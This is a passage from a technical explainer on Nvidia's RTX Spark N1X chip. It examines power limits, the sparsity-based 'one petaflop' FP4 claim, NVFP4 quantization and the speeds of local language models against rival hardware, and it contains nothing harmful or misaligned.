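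An entry on Nvidia's roadmap that HotHardware linked to these chips makes the rumour more plausible. HotHardware gave the entry as "400 petaflop", which must be a slip for 400 teraflops, or 0.4 petaflops. A GPU with 2,560 CUDA cores has 42% as many as the full N1X, and 42% of the N1X's advertised one petaflop is about 400 teraflops.

### Why the same chip runs at different speeds

NVIDIA gives N1X a thermal design power (TDP) of 45 to 80 watts in laptops and 140 watts in desktops. TDP is the sustained power that the chip and its cooling are designed for. Almost all of that power becomes heat. A thin laptop has less room for fans and heat sinks, so its manufacturer may choose a limit near 45 watts, while a thicker laptop can allow 80.

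Performance rises more slowly than power. A chip's power use depends roughly on its clock speed multiplied by the square of its voltage, and higher speeds usually need higher voltage. If voltage rose in proportion to speed, power would grow with the cube of the speed. A chip at 45 watts would then run about 17% slower than one at 80 watts, and a desktop chip at 140 watts would run about 20% faster. This is a textbook approximation, not a measurement of N1X, whose voltages may follow a different curve. Tasks that mostly wait for memory would lose less speed at lower power.

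The TDP also does not limit short bursts. Tom's Hardware's *Surface Laptop Ultra targets 110W TDP for RTX Spark Superchip* (2026) explains that modern chips speed up while they are cool and slow down as heat builds up, so a laptop can perform better in a one-minute benchmark than in an hour of video rendering.

This distinction may explain a confusing figure from June. Microsoft's representatives told Tom's Hardware that the Surface Laptop Ultra was designed around 110 watts for the chip. After publication, Microsoft said it was not targeting a sustained TDP of 110 watts. Nvidia's later range supports the correction, since its maximum for laptops is well below 110 watts. The laptop could still reach 110 watts briefly.

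The CPU and GPU also share the power limit. A game mostly uses the GPU, which can then draw most of the available power, while compiling a large program mostly uses the CPU. A task that keeps both busy leaves less power for each, so the performance gap between a 45-watt and an 80-watt laptop can vary by program.

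## What does "one petaflop" of AI performance mean?

NVIDIA advertises "up to 1 petaflop" of FP4, or 4-bit, AI performance for RTX Spark. The 20-core N1X reaches that rate only when its GPU runs at about 2.5GHz and half of the AI model's weights are zeros that the chip can skip. Few language models have that many zeros in positions the chip can skip. For other models, the peak is half a petaflop at 4 bits and about an eighth of a petaflop at 16 bits, the precision in which developers publish most models.

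### What Tensor Cores do

When a processor multiplies two matrices, or tables of numbers, it calculates each entry of the result by multiplying the numbers in a row of the first by the matching numbers in a column of the second, then adding up the products. A CUDA core handles one pair of numbers per clock cycle. According to NVIDIA's developer site, a Tensor Core multiplies two small matrices and adds the result to a running total in a single instruction.

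Blackwell chips have four Tensor Cores in each block of 128 CUDA cores, according to NVIDIA's white paper on the architecture, so the full N1X has 192 Tensor Cores. Their speed doubles when the numbers they process have half as many bits. For the GeForce RTX 5070, the white paper lists 123.5 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, 246.9 trillion at 8 bits and 493.9 trillion at 4 bits, at the fastest setting for each. A manufacturer that wants a large figure will therefore quote the speed for the shortest format its chip supports.

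### How NVFP4 stores a number

Four bits allow only 16 combinations. NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format, uses one bit for the sign and three for the size, which can be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6. Most weights in a model are much smaller than most of these values and vary widely, so each block of 16 weights shares an 8-bit scale factor that converts the stored values back to roughly their original size.

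Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.75. The usual method matches it to 6, the largest value available, so the scale factor is 0.75 ÷ 6 = 0.125. Five of the block's weights might then turn out like this:

| Original weight | Divided by 0.125 | Stored as | Weight the model uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 0.60 | 4.8 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 0.36 | 2.88 | 3 | 0.375 |
| −0.17 | −1.36 | −1.5 | −0.1875 |
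| 0.02 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |

The largest weight is unchanged, and the smallest becomes zero. The largest absolute error is in 0.60, whose scaled value falls in the wide gap between 4 and 6, so rounding reduces it by a sixth.

The scale factor adds half a bit per weight, so NVFP4 takes 4.5 bits per weight in total. A 120-billion-parameter model stored entirely this way needs 67.5GB, compared with 60GB for the 4-bit values alone and 240GB at 16 bits. MXFP4, an open format that Nvidia's chips also support, has the same eight sizes but uses blocks of 32 weights and allows only powers of two as scale factors. It takes slightly less memory but approximates the original weights less closely.

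### Why sparsity doubles the figure

Multiplying by zero gives zero, so a chip can save time by skipping those multiplications. But finding zeros scattered at random would take too long, so Nvidia's Tensor Cores rely on structured sparsity, a fixed pattern in which two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. The GPU stores the other two weights along with their positions, and multiplies only those weights.

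Skipping multiplications halves the time the chip takes to process the same matrix. Nvidia counts the skipped multiplications in its quoted rate, so that rate doubles even though the chip does no more arithmetic per second.

Models do not normally have this pattern. To create it, a developer has to remove half of the weights, in the positions the pattern requires, and then usually train the model further to recover the lost accuracy. Few developers of language models do this.

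The "up to 1 petaflop" headline on the RTX Spark page does not mention sparsity. But in a footnote to its DGX Spark datasheet, NVIDIA (2026) describes the petaflop figure for the closely related GB10 chip as "Theoretical FP4 TOPS using the sparsity feature" (TOPS are trillions of operations per second). A reply in *1PFLOP*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, gives the same explanation.

### Where one petaflop comes from

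Nvidia's white paper makes it possible to check that N1X's figure includes sparsity too. The RTX 5070 has 48 blocks, like the full N1X, and Nvidia rates it at 987.8 trillion sparse 4-bit operations per second at 2.512GHz, its boost clock. That gives the rate for each block:

987.8 trillion ÷ (48 × 2.512 billion) ≈ 8,192 operations per cycle

N1X uses the same Blackwell generation of Tensor Cores. For one petaflop, it therefore needs a clock speed of:

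10^15 ÷ (48 × 8,192) ≈ 2.54 billion cycles per second, or 2.54GHz

This is close to the 2.5GHz implied by Nvidia's rating of GB10 for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Without sparsity, each block does 4,096 operations per cycle, so N1X would have to run at about 5.1GHz to reach a petaflop, twice the clock speed of the RTX 5070. The advertised figure must therefore include sparsity.

With its 40 blocks, the 18-core version reaches 0.83 petaflops with sparsity and 0.42 without at the same clock speed.

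### What tests have measured

The available measurements come from GB10 computers, not N1X laptops. The two chips have the same GPU design, so the results are a good guide to the N1X's performance at the same clock speed.

One DGX Spark owner wrote a program called nvfp4bench to check Nvidia's claim and published the results in *GB10 really does hit ~1 PFLOP NVFP4 (2:4 sparse)*. The program repeatedly multiplies numbers already in the GPU's registers, its fastest storage, so that memory doesn't slow the test. It reached up to 1,022 teraflops (trillions of operations per second) with sparsity at about 2.6GHz, which matches the calculation above for that speed. Owners of GB10 machines from Asus, HP, Lenovo and Nvidia then ran the program and got between 973 and 1,008 teraflops.

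| Format | Test | Teraflops on GB10 |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit, with sparsity | nvfp4bench | 973 to 1,022 |
| 4-bit | nvfp4bench | 486 to 511 |
| 4-bit | mmapeak | 427 |
| 4-bit, complete matrix multiplication | CUTLASS | 356 to 375 |
| 8-bit | mmapeak | 214 |
| 8-bit | MAMF | 208 |
| 16-bit | MAMF | 100 |

The hardware can therefore reach a petaflop, but an AI program also has to fetch the numbers and write back the results. Using CUTLASS, Nvidia's library for matrix multiplication, nvfp4bench reports about 375 teraflops on a favourable matrix size and attributes the loss to memory bandwidth. Another forum thread, *FP4 on DGX Spark*, reports 356 teraflops with a modified version of the library. On a desktop, it is realistic to expect a little over a third of a petaflop for a complete 4-bit multiplication without sparsity.

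The 8-bit tests agree well, but the 16-bit tests do not. In *Detailed Compute Performance Metrics for DGX Spark*, a forum user ran the mmapeak program and got 213 teraflops at 16 bits, practically the same as at 8 bits. StorageReview's review of the DGX Spark reports 99.8 teraflops with MAMF, which looks for the fastest achievable matrix multiplication. StorageReview's figure is more plausible because it is about half the 8-bit rate, as Nvidia's specifications for other Blackwell chips suggest. The mmapeak program may be counting each 16-bit operation twice.

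Software can also store a model in NVFP4 without gaining the speed of 4-bit arithmetic. *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026) describes a GPU routine called Marlin that, on the DGX Spark, kept the weights in 4 bits but used 16-bit activations, the intermediate values that a model calculates. Marlin printed a warning that the GPU did not support 4-bit arithmetic, but the paper attributes the warning to the routine and not to the chip. A model that runs this way still saves memory, but its arithmetic is limited to the 16-bit rate, around a tenth of the advertised petaflop.

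### Can a laptop sustain it?

In laptops, N1X has 45 to 80 watts instead of GB10's 140. A rough estimate of the effect is possible if power again grows with the cube of clock speed and GB10 needs all of its 140 watts to hold 2.54GHz. The 20-core N1X would then sustain about the following:

| Power limit | Clock speed | Petaflops with sparsity | Petaflops without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140W (desktop) | 2.54GHz | 1.00 | 0.50 |
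| 80W (laptop) | 2.11GHz | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| 45W (laptop) | 1.74GHz | 0.68 | 0.34 |

One nvfp4bench result supports the link between clock speed and throughput. An owner who had limited an Asus GB10 machine to 1.99GHz got 780 teraflops with sparsity, almost exactly what the formula predicts. The link between clock speed and power is much less certain. Laptops will do better than the table suggests if the Tensor Cores need less than 140 watts at full speed, and worse if the CPU is busy at the same time.

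A cool laptop could probably reach a petaflop for a moment, which is enough to justify the words "up to", but it probably could not sustain that speed over a longer task. Even desktop GB10 machines slowed down because of heat when nvfp4bench multiplied very large matrices.

### How much accuracy do models lose?

The 4-bit figure is useful only if models still work well after rounding. NVIDIA reports on its developer site that NVFP4 loses less than 1% in accuracy compared with 8-bit numbers. Those 8-bit numbers are already somewhat rounded, so the loss compared with the original 16-bit model may be slightly larger.

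To use the 4-bit speed, software has to round the activations as well as the weights. *Replay the Curvature* (2026) tests this demanding case on two large language models, Qwen3.5 with 397 billion parameters and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion. Its test set has 15,461 questions on mathematics, programming, science and general knowledge, and its main measure is the rounded model's score as a percentage of the 16-bit model's. If the 16-bit model answered 12,000 questions correctly, a 1% loss would mean 120 more wrong answers. Few users would notice that in conversation, but it could matter in a long task where each step depends on the previous one. The paper also notes that a rounded model can score slightly above 100% by chance. A benchmark of a few hundred questions is therefore a poor way to measure losses of around 1%.

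Most of the damage comes from a small group of weights and activations. *Four Over Six* (2025) simulated different kinds of rounding on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and measured how well the model predicted text from Wikipedia. Storing the values more precisely removed the loss completely, while storing the scale factors more precisely helped little. The worst errors were in values close to the largest in their block, like the 0.60 in the example above.

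The paper's remedy is to match the largest value in some blocks to 4 instead of 6. In the example, the scale factor becomes 0.75 ÷ 4 = 0.1875. The weight of 0.60 becomes 3.2, which is rounded and stored as 3, giving 0.5625 instead of 0.50. The other four weights come out the same as before.

*SOAR* (Yan, Bao and colleagues, 2026) also adjusts the scale factors. Normally, software divides the weights by a scale factor and later multiplies them by the same one. SOAR divides by a more precise number and then searches for the best 8-bit factor to multiply by. This improved accuracy over earlier NVFP4 methods on several language models without using more memory.

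Retraining can recover more accuracy but takes more computation. *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (2026) trains the 4-bit version to match the original model's probabilities for each possible next word. This method restored several of Nvidia's Nemotron models to nearly their 16-bit accuracy without needing all of the original training data. The improvement suggests that simple rounding noticeably reduces accuracy in some of them. The format alone does not determine an NVFP4 model's quality, so anyone downloading one has reason to check how its developer made it.

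### Why other petaflops are different

At a press event in Tokyo on 2 November 2026, Masataka Osaki, Nvidia's head in Japan, compared RTX Spark to a supercomputer that, not long ago, would not have fitted in the room, LevelUp Logy reported. The comparison does not hold for the calculations supercomputers traditionally do. Supercomputer rankings measure speed on 64-bit numbers, which weather models and engineering simulations often need to keep small errors from building up. Roadrunner, the first supercomputer to pass one petaflop, did so at 64 bits in 2008.

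Nvidia's GPUs for PCs are slow at 64-bit arithmetic. According to the Blackwell white paper, they have a few 64-bit units so that programs that need 64-bit arithmetic run correctly, but their 64-bit rate is only 1/64 of their 32-bit rate. If the same ratio applies to N1X, its 64-bit rate is about 0.5 teraflops, or 1/2,000 of a petaflop. *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026) shows a similar gap on a large workstation card, the RTX PRO 6000, with a nominal 2,000 teraflops at 4 bits and a measured 1.85 at 64 bits. The paper's method splits each 64-bit number into many 4-bit pieces that Tensor Cores can process. This makes better use of the card, but each 64-bit multiplication then requires many 4-bit ones.

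Makers of other PC chips usually quote AI performance at 8 bits, so comparing their figures with N1X's petaflop also needs care. N1X's equivalent figure at 8 bits without sparsity is about 250 trillion operations per second at 2.54GHz, a quarter of the advertised number.

Even Nvidia's own products can be hard to compare across generations. The GeForce RTX 5090's headline figure of 3,352 trillion operations per second is about 2.5 times the older RTX 4090's 1,321 trillion, but the first figure is for 4-bit numbers and the second is for 8-bit ones. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive* calculated that the newer card is only 27% faster at 8 bits.

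### Is it a fair number to advertise?

Nvidia has a reasonable case for quoting 4-bit speed. People who run large models on a PC often use 4-bit versions because higher-precision ones would not fit in memory. Nvidia's white paper cites FLUX.dev, an image generator that needs over 23GB at 16 bits and less than 10GB at 4 bits. It made an image in 15 seconds on an RTX 4090 at 16 bits and in just over five seconds on an RTX 5090 at 4 bits. If the pictures look equally good, a speedup from the shorter format is as useful as one from a faster chip. Nvidia also argues that the high arithmetic rate lets the DGX Spark process prompts quickly, though it has much less effect on how fast the machine generates answers.

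The critics' best argument is that the petaflop figure assumes sparsity, which gives users no benefit with ordinary models. In *NVFP4 on DGX Spark / GB10 is broken*, a customer who had bought nine GB10 machines asked Nvidia to publish the rate without sparsity as prominently as the petaflop. Critics also complain about the software, and the same customer cited tests in which 8-bit models, or models in other 4-bit formats, generated answers faster than NVFP4 ones. When Nvidia repeated the petaflop claim for RTX Spark, a DGX Spark owner wrote in a thread titled *Shameless* that there was "no connection between marketing and engineering reality".

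That goes too far, given that several owners have measured a petaflop on GB10. Some of the software complaints are also out of date. Other users told the customer that NVFP4 now worked in popular programs, and one credited Nvidia's employees with most of the fixes. The request for a second number is still fair, and Nvidia could easily meet it. Its white paper for the RTX 5070 already lists both rates, 493.9 and 987.8.

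## How well does it run language models without the cloud?

A small desktop with the 20-core N1X runs Qwen3.8-27B, one of the better models that fit on a PC, at about 13 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. That is about ten English words per second, faster than most people read. Models with more than 100 billion parameters also run if the computer has 128GB of memory. Some of these are faster than Qwen3.8-27B because they use only a small part of their parameters for each token.

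### Processing the prompt and writing the answer

A language model works in two phases. In prefill, it processes the prompt, which includes the user's question, any attached documents and the conversation so far. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it.

During prefill, the chip already has every token of the prompt, so it can fetch some weights from memory once and apply them to hundreds of tokens. Arithmetic speed is therefore the main limit. During decode, the chip works on one token at a time. For each token, it has to read all the weights that the model uses and do only a small calculation with each, so memory bandwidth is the main limit.

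When N1X runs Qwen3.8-27B, its arithmetic units are idle about 99% of the time because reading the model from memory takes much longer than the arithmetic. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, or 54 billion in total. At N1X's theoretical 16-bit peak of about 125 teraflops, that takes less than half a millisecond. But the 4-bit version of the model is an 18GB file, according to Ivanov's *Does the code compile?* (2026), and reading it at N1X's 301GB/s takes 60 milliseconds.

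With a prompt of 8,192 tokens, the arithmetic takes at least 3.5 seconds, while reading the weights once still takes 60 milliseconds. Nvidia's petaflop figure therefore matters for how long the user waits for the first word, but has little bearing on how quickly the rest of the answer follows.

### The speed ceiling

Since the chip has to read the weights for every token it writes, a simple division gives the highest possible decode speed:

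tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

A dense model uses all of its weights for every token. With 70 billion parameters at 4 bits each, it has 35GB of weights. At about 300GB/s, the ceiling is:

300 ÷ 35 ≈ 8.6 tokens per second

A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its weights into groups, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Take one with 120 billion parameters, of which about 5 billion are active at a time. At 4 bits, the chip reads 2.5GB per token:

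300 ÷ 2.5 = 120 tokens per second

The second model needs 60GB of memory instead of 35GB, but its ceiling is 14 times higher. This is why mixture-of-experts models suit N1X, whose memory is large for a PC but not very fast.

### Which models fit

The weights take up most of the memory, but not all of it. The full requirement is roughly:

memory = weights + cache + working space

The cache holds numbers that the model has already calculated for each token of the conversation, so that it does not have to process the earlier text again. These numbers belong to the model's attention layers, which relate each token to the ones before it. Each layer stores two lists of numbers per token, called keys and values, for each of several "heads". The size of the cache is:

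2 × attention layers × heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

Llama 3.3, a dense model with 70 billion parameters, has 80 attention layers with eight key-value heads of 128 numbers each. At 16 bits (two bytes) per number, it needs about 0.33MB of memory per token. A conversation of 32,768 tokens, which Tom's Hardware equates with about 25,000 words, takes 10.7GB on top of the 35GB for its weights.

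The table below sets aside roughly 8GB of memory for Windows and other programs, which is too little for someone with many programs open. Even a Linux computer loses some memory. Voltgrid News' *Qwen3.8 27B Under $6,000* (2026) links to an earlier story in which a 64GB GB10 desktop from Dell matched the 128GB version until it used up its 58.8GB of available memory.

| Memory | Left for AI | Fits | Does not fit |
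|---|---|---|---|
| 24GB | 16GB | A 20-billion-parameter model at 4 bits (about 11GB) | Qwen3.8-27B (18GB) |
| 32GB | 24GB | Qwen3.8-27B (18GB), Nemotron 3.5 Lightning (17GB) | A dense 70-billion-parameter model (35GB) |
| 64GB | 56GB | A dense 70-billion-parameter model with a long document (46GB) | gpt-oss-120b (65GB) |
| 128GB | 120GB | gpt-oss-120b (65GB), Nemotron 3 Super (78GB), DeepSeek V4 Flash at under 3 bits (91GB) | DeepSeek V4 Flash at 4 bits (142GB) |

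For many buyers, the most useful upgrade is the small one from 24 to 32GB, because several good recent models have 27 to 30 billion parameters. Going from 32 to 64GB helps less than buyers might expect. It makes room for longer documents, a second model or a more precise version of the same model, but not for the 120-billion-parameter models that Nvidia advertises.

Small PCs with AMD's newer Gorgon Halo chips already offer 192GB of memory, compared with 128GB here, according to Amir (2026) in *Asus ProArt GR1X joins a crowded RTX Spark field*. That is enough for DeepSeek V4 Flash at 4 bits.

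### A million tokens of context

When NVIDIA unveiled RTX Spark in June, it said the chip could run 120-billion-parameter models with up to a million tokens of context, or about 760,000 words. The company did not name a model, but it almost certainly meant its own Nemotron 3 Super.

That model has 120.6 billion parameters and supports a million tokens, according to NVIDIA's paper, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). In a blog post from its GTC conference, NVIDIA had also recommended it for the DGX Spark, which has the same 128GB of memory. The two obvious alternatives are OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B. *Open-Source Speed Demon* reports that gpt-oss-120b's accuracy was only 22.3% on RULER, a test of long contexts, with a million tokens of input. Nemotron 3 Super scored 91.75% and Qwen3.5-122B scored 91.33%, so Qwen would also fit the wording of the claim.

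With an ordinary design, the cache alone would make this impossible. At Llama 3.3's rate, a million tokens would need 328GB. Nemotron 3 Super avoids the problem by having only eight attention layers among its 88. Another 40 are Mamba-2 layers, which keep a summary of fixed size however long the text becomes, and the remaining 40 contain the experts. *Nemotron 3*, a page of technical notes on the model family, works out the cache at 8 bits per number:

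2 × 8 layers × 2 heads × 128 numbers × 1 byte = 4,096 bytes per token

A million tokens therefore need 4.1GB, and the Mamba-2 layers add a fixed 0.17GB. At 16 bits, the first figure doubles to 8.2GB.

The weights take up more than the 60GB implied by 4 bits per parameter, because the usual 4-bit files keep some parts of the model at higher precision. In the Nvidia developer forum thread *Nemotron 3 Super*, a DGX Spark owner describes a file of about 78GB that occupied about 84GB in use with a context of 16,384 tokens. Extending the context to a million tokens would bring the total to about 88GB. Nvidia's claim is therefore correct about memory, but only for a computer with 128GB.

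Time is a bigger obstacle. For a million-token prompt, the calculations with the weights come to 2.5 × 10^16 operations. The attention layers need even more, because they compare each token with half a million earlier ones on average:

4 × 500,000 × 4,096 × 8 layers × 1 million tokens ≈ 6.6 × 10^16 operations

Here 4,096 is the combined size of the 32 heads that do the comparing. At the theoretical peak of 125 teraflops, the two parts together take about 12 minutes. Using 4-bit arithmetic for the weights would save two or three minutes, but AI programs do not reach the theoretical peak, and a laptop has less power available. So anyone who gives the model several novels can expect to wait more than ten minutes for the first word, and possibly much longer. Later questions about the same text are quicker if the program keeps the cache.

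A DGX Spark owner in another forum thread, *Any one had already deployed this one?*, got 18.5 tokens per second with the default context and 17.6 with a million-token context. The small difference is encouraging, but the user seems to have raised the limit and asked for a long response without filling the context. With a full context, the chip would have to read 4.1GB of cache for every token in addition to about 8GB of weights. On N1X, that would lower the maximum speed from about 37 tokens per second to 24.

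### Measured speeds

The reviewers who tested RTX Spark laptops in October liked their local AI performance. In *NVIDIA RTX Spark N1X Laptop Benchmarks*, Chiappetta (2026) credited the chip with "class-leading GPU and AI performance". In *HP Omnibook Ultra 16 Review*, Killian (2026) found HP's laptop outstanding for local AI but hard to justify at its price for other uses. The version he tested cost $6,229. Tom's Hardware was also impressed by the Surface Laptop Ultra's local AI performance.

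The most useful speed figures come from compact desktops, which StorageReview tested in the autumn and Voltgrid News compared on 28 November. All of them ran Qwen3.8-27B in llama.cpp, a free program for running language models, with a common 4-bit format called Q4_K_M. The figures are output tokens per second:

| Computer | Chip that runs the model | One request | Eight requests, total |
|---|---|---|---|
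| Asus ProArt GR1X | N1X | 13.1 | 40.0 |
| MSI EdgeMesa N | N1X | 13.0 | 39.8 |
| Dell Pro Precision, 64GB | GB10 | 11.0 | 35.3 |
| Corsair FlexPrime V20C | Intel Arc Pro B70 graphics card | 19.8 | 35.4 |

The two N1X machines produced similar results, not far below the hardware's limit. Memory bandwidth of 301GB/s limits an 18GB model to 16.7 tokens per second, and the Asus reached 78% of that. A better program could run somewhat faster, but not much, unless it used speculative decoding, which is described below.

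N1X was 19% faster than GB10, although it has only 10% more bandwidth. Voltgrid News warns that the tests were not identical. The N1X computers ran Windows, while the Dell and the Corsair ran Linux. StorageReview gave the Dell and the Corsair prompts of 8,192 tokens but did not state the prompt length for the N1X machines. Shorter prompts on the N1X machines could explain the part of the speed difference that bandwidth does not.

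With eight requests at once, the N1X machines produced three times as many tokens in total as with one, because they can read the weights once for several users. Each user got only five tokens per second. The Corsair's total rose by less than 80%, so it lost its lead.

For other models, results from GB10 have to stand in for N1X. They are a reasonable guide if one allows for N1X's faster memory. The next table compares decode speeds for one user with the theoretical ceilings. For the mixture-of-experts models, it assumes that the chip reads the same share of the file as the share of parameters that are active:

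| Model | Read per token | Ceiling on N1X | Ceiling on GB10 | Measured on GB10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 18GB | 17 | 15 | 11 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 8.2GB | 37 | 33 | 14 to 18.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.8GB | 106 | 96 | 39 to 41 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 1.7GB | 177 | 161 | 86 |

The mixture-of-experts models reach only about half of their calculated ceilings. Those ceilings are too high, since the parts of a model that every token uses often have more than 4 bits per weight. The chip also needs time between the many small calculations, which matters more when each token takes only a few milliseconds.

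NVIDIA's paper reports that Nemotron 3 Super delivers up to 2.2 times the throughput of gpt-oss-120b, but on a DGX Spark with one user, gpt-oss-120b is at least twice as fast. NVIDIA measured its figure on B200 data centre GPUs with answers of 64,000 tokens, where Nemotron's small cache is a great advantage. At home, speed depends more on the number of active parameters, and gpt-oss-120b has only 5.1 billion, compared with Nemotron's 12.7 billion.

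Prefill speed is harder to estimate. *NVIDIA DGX Spark vs Mac Studio vs RTX-4080* reports 1,159 tokens per second for gpt-oss-120b on a DGX Spark in Ollama, a popular program for running models. At that rate, a 25,000-word prompt would take about 28 seconds. An RTX Spark desktop should be about as fast. A laptop has a lower power limit, so the same prompt could take about 34 seconds at 80 watts or 42 seconds at 45 watts, based on the estimated clock speeds. Decode should slow down much less in a laptop, as long as the memory runs at full speed.

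That prefill rate is only about a tenth of what 125 teraflops would allow for a model with 5.1 billion active parameters. A likely reason is that several hundred tokens processed together need nearly all of the model's experts, while a single token needs only a few. If the program processes the prompt 512 tokens at a time, the chip has to read most of the 65GB file for each batch. That takes a quarter of a second and limits the speed to around 2,150 tokens per second, though larger batches would raise that limit.

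### Against Apple, AMD and GeForce

Bandwidth gives a fair estimate of how the N1X's rivals compare in decode. These are ceilings in tokens per second, not test results:

| Hardware | Bandwidth | Qwen3.8-27B (18GB) | Dense 70-billion model (35GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| N1X, 20 cores | 301GB/s | 17 | 8.6 |
| AMD Ryzen AI Max+ 395 | 256GB/s | 14 | 7.3 |
| Apple M5 Pro | 307GB/s | 17 | 8.8 |
| Apple M5 Max | 614GB/s | 34 | 18 |
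| GeForce RTX 5070, 12GB | 672GB/s | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| GeForce RTX 5090, 32GB | 1,792GB/s | 100 | Does not fit |

An older comparison supports the method. *DGX Spark and Mac Mini for Local PyTorch Development* found that the DGX Spark and a Mac Mini with Apple's M4 Pro ran the smaller gpt-oss-20b at about the same speed. Their GPUs are very different, but both machines have 273GB/s of memory bandwidth.

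N1X and the M5 Pro should be almost equal in decode. HotHardware's claim before the launch that RTX Spark would "definitely" beat the M5 Pro in local AI is therefore too strong for that stage. But N1X is available with 128GB of memory, twice the M5 Pro's maximum, so it can run the 120-billion-parameter models. It also runs software written for CUDA, which Łysoń (2026), in *Test ASUS ProArt GR1X. Komputer przyszłości, którego dziś prawie nikt nie potrzebuje*, considers a good reason for AI developers to prefer it to Apple's or AMD's chips. The M5 Max is a tougher rival, with as much memory as N1X and twice the bandwidth.

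N1X should be slightly faster than AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395 (Strix Halo) at writing answers (decode) and have a larger lead in processing prompts (prefill). Tom's Hardware found that pattern with the DGX Spark, which was generally faster than Strix Halo at decode and much faster at prefill, especially with long prompts.

A separate graphics card is the better choice for any model that fits in its own memory, but it loses that advantage when the model is too large. In the test with gpt-oss-120b, Ollama had to leave 78% of the work to the CPU on a machine with a GeForce RTX 4080. That machine still processed the prompt at 969 tokens per second, not far behind the DGX Spark, but it generated only 12.5 tokens per second, compared with the Spark's 41.

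The Corsair desktop costs $4,000, and its Intel card has 608GB/s of bandwidth and enough memory for Qwen3.8-27B. For one person running a model of that size, it is the fastest of the four machines in StorageReview's comparison, but it does not come as a laptop.

### Speculative decoding

Decode leaves the arithmetic units idle most of the time, and speculative decoding puts them to use. It works like this:

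1. A small draft model, or a small extra part of the main model, guesses the next few tokens.
2. The main model checks all the guesses in one pass, so the chip reads the weights only once.
3. The program keeps the guesses up to the first wrong one, which it replaces with the main model's own choice.
4. The draft model continues from there.

If the first two guesses are right and the third is wrong, the program produces three tokens from one reading of the weights. The main model still determines every token, so the quality of the answer should not change.

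The gain depends on how predictable the text is. Nemotron 3 Super has a built-in way to guess several tokens ahead, which its developers call multi-token prediction. The paper reports that when the model guessed seven tokens at a time, an average of 3.45 tokens were accepted per pass. The average was 3.78 for programming and 2.82 for role-play, where the next word is harder to guess. The speedup is smaller than these numbers because guessing and checking also take time.

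In June, NVIDIA reported that multi-token prediction and other improvements to llama.cpp had doubled the speed of Qwen3.6-27B and made Qwen3.6-35B 1.6 times as fast. The second is a mixture-of-experts model, and the smaller gain makes sense: different guesses call for different experts, so the chip has to read more weights to check them. In September, NVIDIA announced further gains, which also include faster prefill and more efficient code:

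| Software | Hardware | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp | GeForce RTX 5090 | Up to 1.9x |
| vLLM | RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card | 1.2x |
| vLLM | Two linked DGX Sparks | Up to 1.4x |

NVIDIA measured none of these gains on N1X. The RTX 5090 has about six times the bandwidth of N1X, so the 1.9x figure may not apply to N1X. The DGX Spark result is a closer comparison, but it used two computers and vLLM, a program that mostly runs on servers.

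Nvidia reports a 2.6-fold speedup for a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model on two DGX Sparks from combining speculative decoding with a switch from 8-bit weights to the 4-bit NVFP4 format. It also says NVFP4 reduces memory use by about 40%. Reading 40% less data would by itself make text generation about 1.7 times as fast, which leaves a factor of about 1.6 for speculative decoding.

Ivanov's October test is the best sign of what N1X owners can expect. On an Asus computer with GB10, Qwen3.8-27B generated 31 tokens per second, almost three times the speed in StorageReview's test of the same chip. That is twice the limit for an 18GB model if each token requires a full reading of the weights, so Ollama must have produced more than one token per reading. Multi-token prediction is the most likely explanation, although Ivanov's table mentions it only for another model. If so, N1X, with its faster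 memory, could reach about 34 tokens per second when generating code.

### Images, video and fine-tuning

Most image generators start with random noise and refine the whole picture in steps. In each step, the chip applies the same weights to thousands of small patches at once. As in prefill, speed depends mainly on how fast the chip does arithmetic, so a higher power limit helps.

In *I tested NVIDIA's RTX Spark in an ASUS mini PC*, Hunt and Bowden (2026) tested how much RTX Spark gains from a desktop's extra power and cooling, and saw image generation speed up by nearly 22% on the ProArt GR1X. This result is plausible, because power grows roughly with the cube of clock speed, which predicts a 20% gain between an 80-watt laptop and a 140-watt desktop. Bithrey (2026), in *Asus's Nvidia RTX Spark mini PC impressed me*, also praised the GR1X for its AI performance but found the computer expensive.

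Video takes far more computation than still images, since a few seconds contain a hundred or more frames. Nvidia promised in June that RTX Spark could generate 4K video but didn't say how long that would take. Much of the progress comes from shortcuts such as FastH3, a version of the video model MiniMax-H3 that needs only four steps and is seven times as fast as the original, according to Nvidia's September post. Nvidia has also developed software that inserts frames, because video models typically produce only 15 to 20 per second.

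Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on one's own data, needs much more memory than running it. The usual method stores each parameter's value, a correction and two running averages. At 16 bits each, these take up eight bytes per parameter, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs 64GB before counting the training text. StorageReview found that the DGX Spark's 128GB was enough for full fine-tuning at that size. 128GB should be enough on an N1X computer too, but anyone with less memory will have to train only a small set of added parameters.

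### How good are the models that fit?

Qwen3.8-27B has the best reputation of the models for a 32GB computer. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, called it excellent but complained that it "defaults to wildly overthinking things". Like many recent models, it writes out its reasoning before it answers, and long reasoning is a bigger nuisance on a PC than in the cloud. At 13 tokens per second, 5,000 tokens of reasoning take more than six minutes.

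Ivanov compared five open models on GB10 with six programming tasks in different languages. Each model tried every task five times, and automatic tests checked whether the code worked:

| Model | File size | Attempts that passed | Tokens per second | Average time for a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 18GB | 28 of 30 | 31 | 57 s |
| gpt-oss-120b | 65GB | 26 of 30 | 39 | 27 s |
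| DeepSeek V4 Flash, under 3 bits | 91GB | 25 of 30 | 20 | 169 s |
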